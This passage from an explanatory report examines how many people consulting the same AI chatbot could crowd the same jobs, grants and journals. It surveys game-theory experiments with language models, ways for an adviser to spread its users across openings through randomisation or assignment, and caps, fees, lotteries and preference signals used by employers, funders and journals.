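Still, the two copies played as Player 1 and Player 2, which may have given them a way to split up that two graduates in separate chats don't have. The researchers also left the two strongest models out of the games with four to six players because of the cost. The smaller models in those games mostly did badly, especially with three options instead of two, and a job market has thousands of players and options.

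### When a better model becomes a disadvantage

In repeated games, models can see how earlier rounds turned out. Chong and colleagues used the minority game to study how the value of a stronger model changes as more players adopt it. In their theory, a share f of the players use a stronger model and the rest use a weaker one. The weaker model is slightly predictable because each copy picks the side its crowd prefers with probability ½ + e. The stronger model detects this and picks the opposite side with probability q.

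On average, each weaker player adds (½ + e) − (½ − e), or 2e, to the preferred side's lead. Each stronger player reduces the lead by q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1. The sides are level when these two effects cancel out:

(1 − f) × 2e = f × (2q − 1)

Solving for f gives the threshold share, f* = 2e / (2e + 2q − 1). If e is 0.1 and q is 0.8, f* is 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. The table shows what happens on either side of it with 100 players. (All the figures are averages.)

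| Players with the stronger model | On the side the weaker crowd prefers | On the other side | Stronger players who win | Weaker players who win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56 | 44 | 80% | 40% |
| 25 | 50 | 50 | – | – |
| 40 | 44 | 56 | 20% | 60% |

With ten stronger players, the weaker crowd is still the majority, so avoiding it works. With 40, so many players avoid that crowd that they become the majority themselves. A more reliable model lowers the threshold for this reversal. If q rises to 0.9, the threshold falls to 0.20, and above it the stronger players lose 90% of the time.

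The reversal isn't inevitable, because the stronger players could take one another into account. Of the 40 in the last row, 26 could take the less crowded side without making it the majority. If they took turns, each would win 65% of the time, still more than the weaker players' 40%. Chong and colleagues call these two possibilities herding and sharing, and ran a small pilot to see which is closer to how real models behave.

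The pilot had 11 players, some using Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheaper model. Each player could see which side had won the last three rounds. A lone Pro player won about 44% of rounds, and the Flash-Lite players won about 38%. The advantage disappeared with two or three Pro players. When six players used Pro, they won about 27% of rounds, against about 44% for the Flash-Lite players. When all 11 used Pro, they won 30%, less than the 38% they would have won by tossing coins.

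Chong and colleagues used the models' behaviour in other runs to predict that the advantage would vanish at a share of 0.14, and it vanished at about 0.13. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the prediction could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.07 to 0.25. They ran each combination only one to three times, and the lone player's advantage is well within the margin of error.

The reversal with six players is better supported but has a simpler explanation. Six players out of 11 are a majority, so they lose whenever they all make the same choice, whether or not they are trying to outguess the others. The pilot is therefore better evidence that copies of a model choose alike than that they do so because they are trying to outguess the others. Giving each player a private random number didn't restore the advantage, and the next section considers why.

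The 25% threshold comes from a game with two options and can't be used directly for a job market, but the reasoning behind it applies there too. A chatbot that recommends a good, overlooked employer gives its users an advantage while few of their competitors use the same chatbot. Once many do, the employer is no longer overlooked, and the more reliably the chatbot identifies it, the more people apply there.

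### Scarce places make it harder

Two studies of the El Farol problem suggest that more capable AI agents can crowd a scarce resource more than simple ones. In one of Mori and Johnson's games, four agents repeatedly decided whether to request one of two places. If more than two asked, the system was overloaded and everyone who had asked lost. Agents deciding by coin toss would overload it in 31% of rounds. Small language models overloaded it in 54% of rounds, and larger ones, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 73%.

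The comparison between larger and smaller models is weak, because the runs also differed in the personalities that Mori and Johnson gave the agents and in how much randomness they added. Personality made a large difference. With three agents and one place, optimists caused an overload in 89% of rounds and cautious agents in 25%, about the same as well-chosen random behaviour. Contrarians, told to do the opposite of what they expected others to do, still caused an overload in 70% of rounds.

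Mori and Johnson say that similar reasoning pushes agents to act together. Their figures for those personality groups only partly support this, because the choices of different agents in a group were almost uncorrelated. The optimists caused overloads mostly by asking too often, which resembles a general rise in applications more than herding.

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents, built on very small language models such as GPT-2, compete for between one and six places. With two places, simple agents that made requests at random caused fewer overloads than a mixture of different models that learned from experience. With five places, the mixture did better and almost never caused an overload. The ranking reversed at about one place for every two agents.

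Group size explains much of this result. When the agents could sense which others behaved like them, they usually settled into two opposing groups of three, with one agent in neither group. Three agents acting together can fit when there are five places, but not when there are only two.

"Intelligence" in the paper's title means a mixture of models, learning and group formation. The agents were far weaker than any current chatbot. The random agents also had a hidden advantage, because Johnson set their chance of making a request to match the number of places per agent. Applicants could do the same only if they knew how many people they were competing with.

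Most sought-after openings are scarce enough to be well into the range where Johnson's more sophisticated agents did worse. The latest ERC Starting Grants call, for example, has about one grant for every 21 applicants. But these games exaggerate one kind of harm, because an overload in them leaves everyone who asked with nothing, while a crowded employer or funder still fills its places. In a real market, the waste comes from the effort of unsuccessful applicants and the openings they neglected.

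### Whether live data would help

If crowding persists because people can't see it, giving a chatbot current application numbers might help, depending on how the model interprets them. The Facebook users took a long queue as a warning, but an AI model might take it as a sign that the option is good.

The experiment by Hashemi and colleagues (October 2026), in which models chose songs, gives some reason to worry that crowding won't correct itself. The models followed popularity counts more than people had in Music Lab, and were worse at recovering from a bad start. In 15 of Music Lab's 16 worlds, people's choices moved closer to the songs' underlying appeal in the second half of the experiment. The models' choices showed no consistent improvement, and on average almost none when the most popular songs came first. With that ordering, the recommendations of the first 30 listeners predicted a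 song's later success better than the song's own appeal did, for all 13 models.

This weakness may shrink as models improve, and a model that accounts for how each additional applicant lowers the odds might interpret the same numbers correctly. The experiment doesn't test that, but it suggests that developers shouldn't assume a chatbot will steer people away from crowds just because it has applicant numbers.

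A model without live data learns about crowding late. Suppose a graduate scheme is swamped with applications one autumn. Rejected applicants complain online that winter, and their complaints go into the training text for a model released the following year. People may still be using that model a year later. By then the scheme could have expanded, or its reputation for being impossible to get into could have scared applicants away. Older praise for the employer may also outweigh a few recent complaints in the training text, so the model's advice might not reflect the crowding at all.

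Delayed data can keep a crowd moving between options without shrinking it. For example, 100 graduates a year might choose between two equally good employers with 50 places each. Sixty follow a chatbot that recommends whichever employer had fewer applicants two years ago, and the other 40 split evenly. If the first employer gets 80 applications for two years running, the chatbot sends its followers to the second for the next two years, then back to the first for two years, and so on. Each year, one employer gets 80 applications and the other gets 20, so 30 places stay empty. The market still looks perfectly balanced over four years because each employer averages 50 applications a year.

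If the chatbot used fresher data, such as last year's figures, its followers would switch every year, but 30 places would still stay empty each time. The followers would spread out only if the figures changed while they were still choosing, so that later applicants could respond to earlier ones. Job boards with rolling applications allow this if the numbers update faster than the chatbot sends people. A chatbot that uses figures updated overnight and recommends the vacancy with the fewest applicants to everyone who asks could send it several times as many applicants as it needs by the evening.

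Grant calls and contests with a single deadline give applicants much less chance to adjust, because most organisers announce the number of entries only after closing. Authors usually can't see how many papers are waiting at a journal either. By the time researchers learned that applications for ERC Starting Grants had jumped by 60%, it was too late to change their plans. Next year's applicants can all read that figure, and so can any chatbot that searches the web. If most of them apply elsewhere because of it, the grants will be easier to win than they expected, which will benefit those who still apply.

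## How an adviser could spread its users out

A chatbot's developer could reduce crowding by having it give different advice to people who compete with one another. The mildest ways are to ask users more about themselves and to give them longer lists of openings. The chatbot could also choose partly at random among good openings, or keep count of where it has sent people and assign new users to less crowded ones.

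### Asking more and listing more

A question spreads users out only if they answer it differently and their answers change the recommendation. Suppose a chatbot asks finance graduates where they want to work and recommends one bank per region. If 60% want to work in the capital and 20% in each of two other regions, the agreement rate is 44%, and the capital's bank still gets 60% of the applications. Questions about finished projects or disliked tasks would probably divide graduates better than questions about ambitions, because many graduates have the same ambitions.

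Basic background details may not be enough. Ballestero and colleagues repeated their naming game with personas that copied the gender, age, occupation, ethnicity and education of real participants. When the game rewarded different answers, models with personas still agreed significantly more often than people did. If the two players were different models, personas didn't help at all. This is a harsh test, though, because someone's education affects which jobs suit them much more than which colour they name.

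Longer lists include names that a model would otherwise leave out. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models for a metaphor about time, 132 of the 750 answers listed several. The answers used 37 different images, 26 of which appeared only in those lists. The effective number of images was 6.2 with the lists and 1.9 without them, on a measure that gives rare answers more weight than the Herfindahl index does.

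A long list of employers does little to spread users out if most of them take the first name on it, unless the chatbot shuffles the order for each user. Shuffling doesn't hurt users when the employers are equally good for them, but otherwise it sends some people to worse employers.

Researchers disagree about whether developers have to retrain their models to get more variety. Jiang and colleagues concluded that they do, after a sampling method meant to increase variety barely helped. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that this method may not increase variety in the first place, and that rewording the prompt reliably does. This could help now, since anyone can reword a prompt, but they measured how much the text varied, and a reworded prompt could produce more varied sentences about the same six employers.

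### What random advice can achieve

Choosing at random can spread out even users with identical profiles. Suppose that in the earlier market of 100 applicants and 100 single-place openings, ten openings are worth 2, the other ninety are worth 1, and everyone sends one application. The table shows how much random choice can achieve in this market, using the large-market formula.

| How people choose | Share who try the ten best | Total value | Expected value of trying one of the ten best | Expected value of trying an ordinary one |
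|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot sends everyone to the ten best | 100% | 20.0 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Each applicant knows the odds and chooses selfishly | 27% | 68.6 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Everyone picks evenly among all 100 | 10% | 69.5 | 1.26 | 0.63 |
| The chatbot uses the best random split | 16% | 70.6 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| The chatbot assigns one user to each opening | 10% | 110.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

(In the last row, the expected values are for users who go where the chatbot sends them.)

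The best split is 16% because an extra applicant adds value only where nobody else would have applied. At that split, each of the ten best openings has a 20% chance of getting no applicants, and each ordinary opening has a 39% chance. An extra applicant therefore adds 0.39 on average at either kind of opening, so moving people from one kind to the other gains nothing.

Sending everyone to the ten best openings gives a total of 20 out of a possible 110. The best random split raises that to 70.6, but little of the gain comes from the chatbot's knowledge of which openings are better. When everybody uses the same chatbot, a random split made without that knowledge still gives 69.5.

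Even that small gain depends on users following the chatbot's advice. At the best split, a user sent to an ordinary opening can expect 0.65 but would get 0.99 by trying one of the ten best. Game theorists call this an obedience problem. If users know the odds, they will switch until 27% are trying the ten best, and the total will fall to 68.6, below what they would get by picking blindly. Users can also keep asking. One answer in six names one of the ten best, so getting one would take about six attempts. A rival chatbot could attract users by naming the best openings every time, at least until those openings became too crowded.

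### Whether models can randomise

Copies of a model can't follow a random split unless they can make independent random choices. *The Same Dice*, a page on Artificial Wasteland, a website built by instances of Claude, reports a November 2026 test that put the same questions to 320 fresh copies of one Claude model, in groups of forty. When asked simply for a number from 1 to 100, all forty copies in the group said 37.

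The site told another group to give a number that few of the others would choose. Most of these copies looked for a source of randomness, found a session identifier in their surroundings and reduced it to a number by hand. But all forty had the same identifier, and 18 of them got 60. Two copies picked at random from this group would match about 22% of the time, compared with 1% for two rolls of a hundred-sided die. A third group also learned that the copies shared the same surroundings. They avoided the obvious choices but still clustered, with nine choosing 58 and nine choosing 86.

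The copies spread out once each had something of its own to work from. Forty copies with private tokens gave 32 different numbers, while forty random picks would give 33 on average. Giving each copy its own name, shuffling a list separately for each, or letting them use software tools worked about as well.

The copies had no reason to prefer one of those numbers over another. The site also asked the first group which of twelve real projects they would take up that night. All forty chose the same project, and one copy explained that it could finish and check the work in a single night. Careers advice is more like this question, because a model can usually give a sensible reason for its favourite. To spread people out, it would have to recommend something else to some of them despite that reason.

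Ballestero and colleagues explain that if a model always gives the same answer to the same input, two copies with the same input are certain to match. For the copies to differ, either the model or the input has to contain some randomness. A player who picks uniformly at random from *n* options will differ from another player with probability (*n* − 1)/*n*, whatever the other player does.

In experiments, getting models to randomize their own answers had limited success. The highest temperature settings reduced agreement, but not to the human level, and made three of the models unintelligible. Telling a model that it faced an exact copy of itself lowered agreement by only two percentage points. Models did better when they wrote a long list and then picked from it, but they didn't pick evenly. It would be more reliable for ordinary software to draw a random number and for the model to use that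 number to pick from a list of suitable openings.

The model also has to use the number. In the minority-game pilot by Chong and colleagues, each player's prompt included a private random number that the player could use or ignore. The stronger model's choices matched the obvious rule (one side below a half, the other side above it) 58% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%. This would happen if only about a sixth of the choices followed the number and the rest ignored it. The copies still chose alike to some extent, which helps explain why private numbers didn't restore the stronger model's advantage. The lone stronger player also lost its small advantage, perhaps because it randomised even though it had no crowd to avoid.

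### Why the right amount of randomness depends on market share

Chong and colleagues prove that a stronger model needs more randomness as more players use it. When a share *f* of players use it, they can stay ahead of the others only by replacing more than this fraction of their choices with coin tosses:

1 − 2e(1 − *f*) / ((2q − 1)*f*)

With the values used earlier (e = 0.1 and q = 0.8), the formula gives the following results.

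| Share using the stronger model | Choices to replace with coin tosses | Highest win rate this allows |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0% | 80% |
| 40% | 50% | 65% |
| 50% | 67% | 60% |
| 75% | 89% | 53% |
| 90% | 96% | 51% |

Randomizing at a fixed rate only postpones the problem. If the stronger players always toss a coin for half their choices, they start losing at a threshold of 40% instead of 25%. Chong and colleagues write that when almost everyone uses the stronger model, it "avoids a loss only by being ignored".

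The market of 100 openings follows a similar pattern. If people who don't use the chatbot spread themselves evenly, a chatbot that advises up to 7% of applicants does the most good by sending all its users to the ten best openings. If it advises a quarter of applicants, it should send only 35% of its users there. That share falls to 22% if it advises half of applicants and 16% if it advises all of them. A popular chatbot should therefore give more varied advice than an obscure one, even if both have the same information.

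A copy of a model answering one person has no information on how many others are asking. Its developer can count them and could pass the number on. But how widely the model should spread its users depends on what share of the people competing for particular openings use the chatbot, which may be 60% for graduate jobs in banking and 5% for jobs in nursing.

### Assigning users to openings

Random advice leaves so much value unclaimed because some users, choosing independently, still pick the same opening. Under the best random split, 39% of the ordinary openings get no applicants. A chatbot that assigned one user to each opening would fill all of them and raise the total from 70.6 to 110.

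The game theorist Robert Aumann described the general idea in 1974. A trusted adviser uses a rule everyone knows to choose a combination of actions, one for each person, then tells each person privately which action to take. The rule is a correlated equilibrium if nobody can gain by disobeying while the others obey. Traffic lights are the usual example, since a driver who sees green has good reason to expect the other road to have red.

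Suppose two graduates each apply to one of two openings, worth 1.5 and 1, and an employer with two applicants picks one at random. Without advice, the only stable strategy both can share is to try the better opening 80% of the time, which gives each an expected 0.9. An adviser could instead toss a coin to decide which graduate to send to each opening. Each would then expect 1.25 before the toss. The graduate sent to the lesser opening gets 1 there and could expect only 0.75 by joining the other graduate, so both do best to follow the advice.

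The assignment of 100 users only just passes the same test. A user with an ordinary opening is certain to get 1. If they switched to one of the ten best, each of which already has an applicant, they would have a 50% chance of getting 2, which averages out to the same 1.

If the ten best were worth 2.2 each, switching would be worth 1.1 and users would be tempted to switch. The adviser could prevent this by secretly sending a second user to three of the ten, chosen at random. A user considering a switch wouldn't know which three, so they could expect only 0.99 from it. Three ordinary openings would go empty, and the total would be 109 out of a possible 112.

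To assign people this way, a chatbot would need to know which openings are good, how many places each one has, where it has already sent people, roughly how many users will follow its advice, and how likely each employer is to accept each person. The example avoids the last requirement by making every applicant equally suitable.

The chatbot would also need information about people it doesn't advise. If it assigns only 50 of the 100 applicants and the others pick at random, the total is about 80, which achieves only a quarter of the possible gain over having everyone pick at random. Competing chatbots could make matters worse. If two chatbots each advised 50 people and worked down the same ranking without sharing records, they would send two applicants to each of the top 50 openings and none to the rest, for a total of 60. The total would be about 82 if each chatbot picked its ordinary openings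 at random instead.

### Recommenders that allow for crowding

Some job recommenders are built to help spread their users out. In *Designing labor market recommender systems*, Alfonso Naya, Bied and colleagues (2021) studied a system that the French employment service was developing. They tested it on 2019 records of 60,299 job seekers and 18,873 vacancies in transport and logistics in the Rhône-Alpes region, so no job seeker saw the recommendations.

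The system estimated each person's chance of getting each job and recommended the vacancy with the highest chance. Although job seekers outnumbered vacancies by three to one, fewer than a tenth of the vacancies were anyone's top recommendation. In a smaller sample, the recommendations were also more concentrated than the actual contacts between job seekers and employers. This is direct evidence that a recommender can concentrate job seekers on fewer vacancies than they would have chosen without it.

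The researchers then calculated how crowding would affect people's chances, assuming that everyone applied to their first recommendation and that employers considered the strongest candidates first. Half the job seekers had at least 90 stronger rivals. If 90 rivals each have a 5.6% chance of taking the job, the chance that none of them does is 0.944⁹⁰, or about 0.6%. Multiplying by that figure reduces a person's apparent 5.6% chance to about 0.03%.

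Alfonso Naya and colleagues spread job seekers out using optimal transport, a mathematical method for moving goods from many sources to many destinations at the lowest total cost. Their plan distributes all the job seekers over all the vacancies at once. It gives every vacancy an equal share, about 3.2 job seekers each, and maximizes the sum of their estimated chances within that limit. The exact problem takes too long to solve with more than a billion possible pairs, so the researchers added a term that smooths the plan by dividing each person among many vacancies.

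The adviser can turn this plan into a recommendation by giving each person the vacancy where their share is largest, or by drawing a vacancy for them at random, using their shares as probabilities.

| | Best vacancy for each person | Optimal transport, largest share | Optimal transport, random draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median number of rivals | 229 | 29 | 3 |
| Median chance of the job, ignoring rivals | 5.6% | 4.9% | 1.1% |
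| Median chance, counting rivals | under 0.1% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| Chance at the bottom tenth of job seekers, counting rivals | almost zero | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Chance at the top tenth, counting rivals | 3.6% | 5.1% | 3.5% |

Taking the largest share reduces relevance only slightly and greatly improves the median person's chance. It still leaves about 80% of vacancies with almost no recommendations, because many people can have their largest share in the same vacancy. The random draw solves that problem but makes the typical recommendation much less suitable. Smoothing probably causes part of this loss, because it gives some weight to poor matches, which the draw then sometimes picks. The random draw does most for the people with the worst prospects.

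The table exaggerates the benefit by assuming that everyone applies. In the later French email trial, a recommendation raised the application rate by about one percentage point. At that rate, recommending a vacancy to 230 people would bring it only two or three extra applicants. The gains in the table would be more accurate for a chatbot whose users mostly followed its advice.

*ReCon*, by Mashayekhi, Kang and colleagues, builds optimal transport into the training of the recommender itself. The system learns to predict which jobs suit people, but training also penalizes it for spreading them unevenly across jobs. A single setting controls the size of the penalty. Once trained, the system can make recommendations to a new job seeker without recomputing matches for the whole market, which would suit a chatbot that answers people one at a time.

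The researchers tested it on past applications from VDAB, the Flemish employment service, and the job site CareerBuilder. At some settings it spread recommendations more evenly while predicting people's real applications about as well as before, and occasionally better. But both samples were small and contained more jobs than job seekers, which makes spreading easier. The test also counted a recommendation as correct only if the person had applied for that job, so recommending a good job the person had never heard of counted as an error.

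Mashayekhi and colleagues also describe a simpler system proposed for LinkedIn. It forecasts how many applications each posting will get, then moves postings up or down the rankings so that none gets too many or too few. This requires only a forecast for each posting. A chatbot that searched such a job board would benefit without having to track its own users.

### Whether spreading people out is fair to them

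Someone who asks where to apply wants the best answer for themselves, and may object if the adviser also considers its other users. Alfonso Naya and colleagues expected this to be an obstacle, because their optimal-transport recommendations look worse to each person if competition from others is ignored.

However, good advice already takes the chance of success into account. In the market of 100 openings, if everyone else is applying to the ten best, a user gets an expected value of 0.20 by joining them and 1.00 by applying to an ordinary opening, so the ordinary opening is the better advice. An adviser that cared only about each user, and knew how crowded each opening was, would keep steering people away from the ten best until only 27% were applying to them. That would raise the total value from 20 to 68.6 without asking anyone to make a sacrifice. Users' interests conflict only beyond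 that point, where random advice can add at most another 2.0.

Users might agree to that last step too if they could decide before the draw, since each would expect 0.71 from the best random split and 0.69 from selfish choice. But this argument fails when some applicants are much stronger than others. A candidate whom every employer would pick is sure to get 2 by applying to one of the ten best openings. If the chatbot put this person in the same lottery as everyone else, they would expect only 1.16, so they would be right to ignore its advice. A lottery is easiest to defend among openings that are about equally good for the person asking.

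Counting only the chance of success would be unfair in another way. When the French system ranked vacancies purely by people's chances, it often recommended jobs with lower pay or shorter contracts than they wanted. The researchers scored how well each job matched a person's profile and wishes on a scale from 0 to 1. For the fifth of people who lost most, the score fell by 0.67 compared with ranking by fit alone. When the system multiplied the chance by the fit, the equivalent fall was 0.20, and people kept most of the improvement in their chances. (*A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* later tested a similar combination in the field.)

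A chatbot can give random advice honestly if it explains what it is doing, for example by telling a user that five employers suit them about equally and are listed in random order. It would be dishonest to call one of them the user's best option after picking it by lottery or keeping a better one for somebody else. An assignment system has to keep each user's recommendation private, but it can publish the rule it follows. Users should also be able to ask for an ordinary ranking, although some would do so, which would bring back some of the crowding.

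Computer scientists have a stricter standard called envy-freeness, under which no user would rather have another user's recommendations. The best random split fails it, since people whose recommendations are worth an expected 0.65 would prefer the openings worth 0.99. Still, a random draw doesn't favour anyone for being rich or well connected. The university recommendations described earlier also spread students out, but by directing poorer students to less prestigious places.

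### What developers have published

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need good judgment for situations their instructions don't address. Several of its five values are relevant to crowding, but they support different responses.

According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the spec's foundation is faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI describes as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them". This favours the person asking, but minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. Those affected plausibly include other applicants and overlooked employers. Because the harm becomes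 noticeable only when a million answers are similar, a model that considers only the consequences of its own reply will not detect the harm in naming the famous firm.

The other two values are reasons for the chatbot to explain how it chose. Honesty covers what a model does and what it is uncertain about, so a model that has no information on how many people are applying should say so. Supporting human agency means helping people understand their options and choose for themselves, which is easier when the chatbot explains several choices than when it assigns one opening. The update also contains guidance on using conversations and memories to work out what a person wants. If models follow it, their advice should become more personal and so vary more, at least among people whose circumstances differ.

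In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticises many of the spec's new examples because several considerations already settle their answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Crowding is a difficult case because helping one user as much as possible can leave users worse off as a group.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* states that the company's mission is to ensure that the world "safely makes the transition through transformative AI". This mission concerns society as a whole but is too general to determine how a model should advise one graduate whose competitors are asking the same question.

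Businesses that build on these models can give them more specific instructions. OpenAI lets them direct their own applications within limits it sets. A job site could therefore instruct the model to check how many people have applied for a vacancy before recommending it, and to tell users that it does so.

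## What employers, journals, funders and contest organisers can do

Organisations that receive applications can respond to crowding without changing the AI models. They can cap or charge for applications, let people mark the openings they most want, choose by lottery, or publish how crowded they are. Most of these tools reduce the volume of applications or the work it causes. Fewer change how applications are spread across openings, which is the part of the problem that many people consulting the same AI model would cause.

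### Why a limit can help the people it restricts

Arnosti, Johari and Kanoria's *Managing congestion in matching markets* models a job website where applying and reading applications both take effort. An employer must read an application to learn whether the person suits the job, and make an offer to learn whether they are still available. Employers go through their applications until somebody accepts.

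When jobs are scarce, an extra application helps its sender mostly by taking a job from someone else. Applicants therefore send more applications than is good for them as a group, which Arnosti and colleagues call a "tragedy of the commons". Suppose there are two applicants for every job, half of all applicants would suit any given job, and the effort of each application equals 0.5% of what the job is worth to the applicant. If employers can read applications with little effort, the equations in their model give these results.

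| | No limit | Limit of six | Higher cost that cuts applications to six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications per person | 69 | 6 | 6 |
| Chance of a job | 50% | 49% | 49% |
| Total cost of applying, as a share of the job's value | 35% | 3% | 34% |
| Expected gain after that cost | 15% | 46% | 15% |

Without a limit on applications, the average employer receives 139 and reads about three before filling the job. The effort put into almost all the others is wasted. A limit of six triples what applicants can expect to gain and leaves only about 1% of jobs unfilled.

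If jobs outnumber applicants and applying takes very little effort, employers suffer instead. They keep making offers to people who have already accepted another job, and the effort of reading applications can cancel out the entire benefit of hiring. Arnosti and colleagues prove that in such a market some limit on applications makes both sides better off.

A fee has the same effect on employers as a limit, but in this model it never helps applicants. In the example, cutting applications to six would mean raising the cost of each from 0.5% to 5.7% of the job's value, which would leave applicants very slightly worse off than no intervention. This assumes that nobody benefits from the extra cost. A fee can fund something useful, but a longer form mostly wastes applicants' time.

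Under its *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025), the AI conference IJCAI-ECAI charges $100 for a submission if any of its authors appears on another one, and uses the proceeds to support reviewers. Someone with a single paper usually pays nothing. The two sites that merged to form the freelance site Upwork limited applications, and Upwork later switched to selling the credits that freelancers need to apply.

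The model assumes people apply to openings at random, so it only captures the effect of application volume. If applicants share an adviser, a limit could backfire. In the earlier market of 100 applicants and 100 openings, about 64 places fill if everyone sends one application to one of the chatbot's ten favourites and another somewhere else. If a job site then allowed only one application each and everyone kept the one to a favourite, only ten places would fill. A limit on a person's total applications can remove the ones that were spreading people out. A limit set by one popular journal or employer avoids this because people can still apply elsewhere.

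### What caps have done so far

The best-known cap is the US National Institutes of Health's limit of six applications a year per lead researcher. It took effect with the September 2025 deadline and exempts training and conference grants, according to NIH (2025).

Applications have kept rising. According to NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026), the May 2026 round had a record 33,640 applications, and the January 2027 round had passed 35,000 before the small-business deadlines. In most meetings, review panels now discuss 30% to 35% of applications, down from about half.

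The cap may still have had an effect, because nobody knows how many applications there would have been without it. AAMC's *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026) describes how NIH has been making fewer awards and taking longer to make them, and researchers who miss out have good reason to apply again. But few researchers had been sending more than six applications, so the cap couldn't have offset a general rise.

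Preprints show the same pattern. Since October 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two papers a month (Torres, *No. 028*, 2026). Submissions had doubled in the two years before the cap (Gault, 2026), and in its first month they reached a record 42,152 (Times Higher Education, *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, 2026). One month is a short test, and co-authors can get around the cap by taking turns to submit.

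ICLR, one of the largest AI conferences, received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 meeting (ICLR, 2026). For 2027, it allows each author up to 20 papers, only one of which may have no qualified reviewer among its authors. Fewer than 0.2% of authors had submitted more than 20 the year before. According to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026), submissions still look set to pass 60,000.

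Arbuzov and colleagues simulated such limits in a model fitted to two experiments in which another conference, NeurIPS, reviewed the same papers twice. In the model, ICLR's rule for new authors saved about 4% of reviewing hours and didn't improve the selection. Newcomers made up 29% of authors but led 76% of the papers the rule blocked. A much stricter limit of two papers per lead author saved 24% of the hours but kept out about 6% of the best papers.

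One proposal is to change how papers are reviewed instead of capping submissions. Each submission would name one of its authors as a reader, these readers would rank short summaries, and only the top-ranked papers would get full reviews. In a simulation, this took a little over half of today's expert hours and accepted more of the good papers. Nobody has yet measured how well people judge papers from such summaries, so both results depend on an assumption about that. The advantage over a cap is that the number of readers grows with the number of papers.

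People can also get round a cap by changing the names on a submission. *Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026) suggests that per-author caps mostly remove names from papers that teams submit anyway. At ICLR 2025 the busiest first author had seven papers and the busiest last author, typically the head of a group, had 34, so a team could often comply by dropping its most senior name. Under the new-author rule, teams could instead add a name, and ICLR warns that qualified reviewers may sell or trade "gift authorships". When NIH consulted on a separate plan to limit how many grants one person can hold, respondents warned that investigators could hand the formal role to a colleague and stay in charge, according to NIH's *What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap* (2026).

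When an author exceeds a submission limit, co-authors who kept to it may lose their papers too. ICLR rejects papers over the limit at random. *Dissecting Submission Limit in Desk-Rejections* (2025) gives the example of a student whose only paper is rejected because the professor who co-wrote it submitted too many. The rejection hardly affects the professor, but the student may have needed the paper to get a job. The paper also proves that no rejection rule can always avoid penalising co-authors in this way.

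The cap most likely to affect concentration is the American Journal of Political Science's *New AJPS Submission Cap Policy* (2026). It limits each person to three submissions in any twelve months, including co-authored ones, with a possible waiver for a fourth. Submissions had risen 19% in a year, and one scholar had sent six papers in four months. The editors know of nobody who has recently published more than three papers there in twelve months, so they expect to lose little. They hope prolific authors will send their other papers to journals that fit them better.

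A cap on submissions per author would move papers away from a journal crowded by a few people who submit a lot. But herding involves many people who each apply once. If a chatbot sends 2,000 authors to the journal with one paper each, all of them are within the limit.

### Letting applicants mark real interest

Now that applying takes little effort, employers can no longer infer from an application that the person is interested in the job. Tilson, Jing and colleagues, whose study of US medical residencies came up earlier, also point out that applicants often conceal which jobs they prefer. An employer with 1,000 applications may then interview the fifty who look strongest on paper, most of whom will go elsewhere, and overlook good candidates who would have accepted an offer.

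Preference signals restore some of that information. The organiser of a market gives each applicant a few signals to attach to applications, and a signal sent to one employer can't be sent to another. If everyone sends 78 applications, the 2023 average for US medical students, and has five signals, only about one application in sixteen carries a signal. A hospital with 1,000 applications would have about 64 with signals and could read those first.

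The American Economic Association has run such a scheme since 2006, giving each economist looking for a first job two signals to send to employers. *The Job Market for New Economists* (Coles, Cawley and colleagues, 2010) estimated that a signal raised the chance of an interview by about seven percentage points. The economists chose where to send their signals, so some of that difference may reflect a better fit with those employers.

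US residency programmes in otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat medicine) began a trial in the 2020–21 season that gave each applicant five signals. In a survey by Pletcher, Chang and colleagues (2022), applicants reported interview offers from 58% of the programmes they had signalled and 14% of the others. The programme they would have signalled next, given one more signal, offered an interview in only 23% of cases. Applicants presumably liked and suited that programme nearly as well as the ones they signalled, so much of the gap between 58% and 23% probably comes from the signal itself.

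Some specialties have since raised the number of signals to 25 or more. With that many, programmes give few interviews to applicants who haven't signalled them, so applying more widely gains little. The signals then act as an informal cap on applications, though students can still apply to programmes they haven't signalled.

Theory gives mixed support. Arnosti and colleagues cite two models in which scarce signals lead to more matches, and one by Kushnir in which they lead to fewer because applicants fail to coordinate where they send them. A shared adviser could cause that failure. Suppose 100 applicants have two signals each and there are 100 programmes. If the signals spread evenly, each programme gets two and can see which applicants are especially interested. If a chatbot steers everyone towards the same ten programmes, those ten get an average of twenty signals each and the other 90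 get none.

Well-used signals of interest work against herding. A famous department already assumes that candidates want to come, so a signal there adds little. It is worth more at a good regional university that doubts whether a strong candidate would accept. An adviser that took this into account would suggest different places to different people, because the places likely to doubt a candidate's interest depend on the candidate. Signalling schemes are cheap to run, but they need a central body to count the signals, because a single employer can't stop candidates from calling every other employer their first choice too.

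### Drawing lots among good applications

Grant proposals take weeks to write, and the writing does not directly benefit the funder. In *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, Gross and Bergstrom (2019) ask how much research a grant programme supports after subtracting the research applicants gave up to write proposals.

In one model of grant competitions, researchers with better ideas find it easier to write a strong proposal, and everyone keeps improving their proposal until more effort is no longer worthwhile. As grants become scarcer, good researchers have to work harder to stand out from each other. The average funded project improves, but the wasted effort eventually grows to match the project's value.

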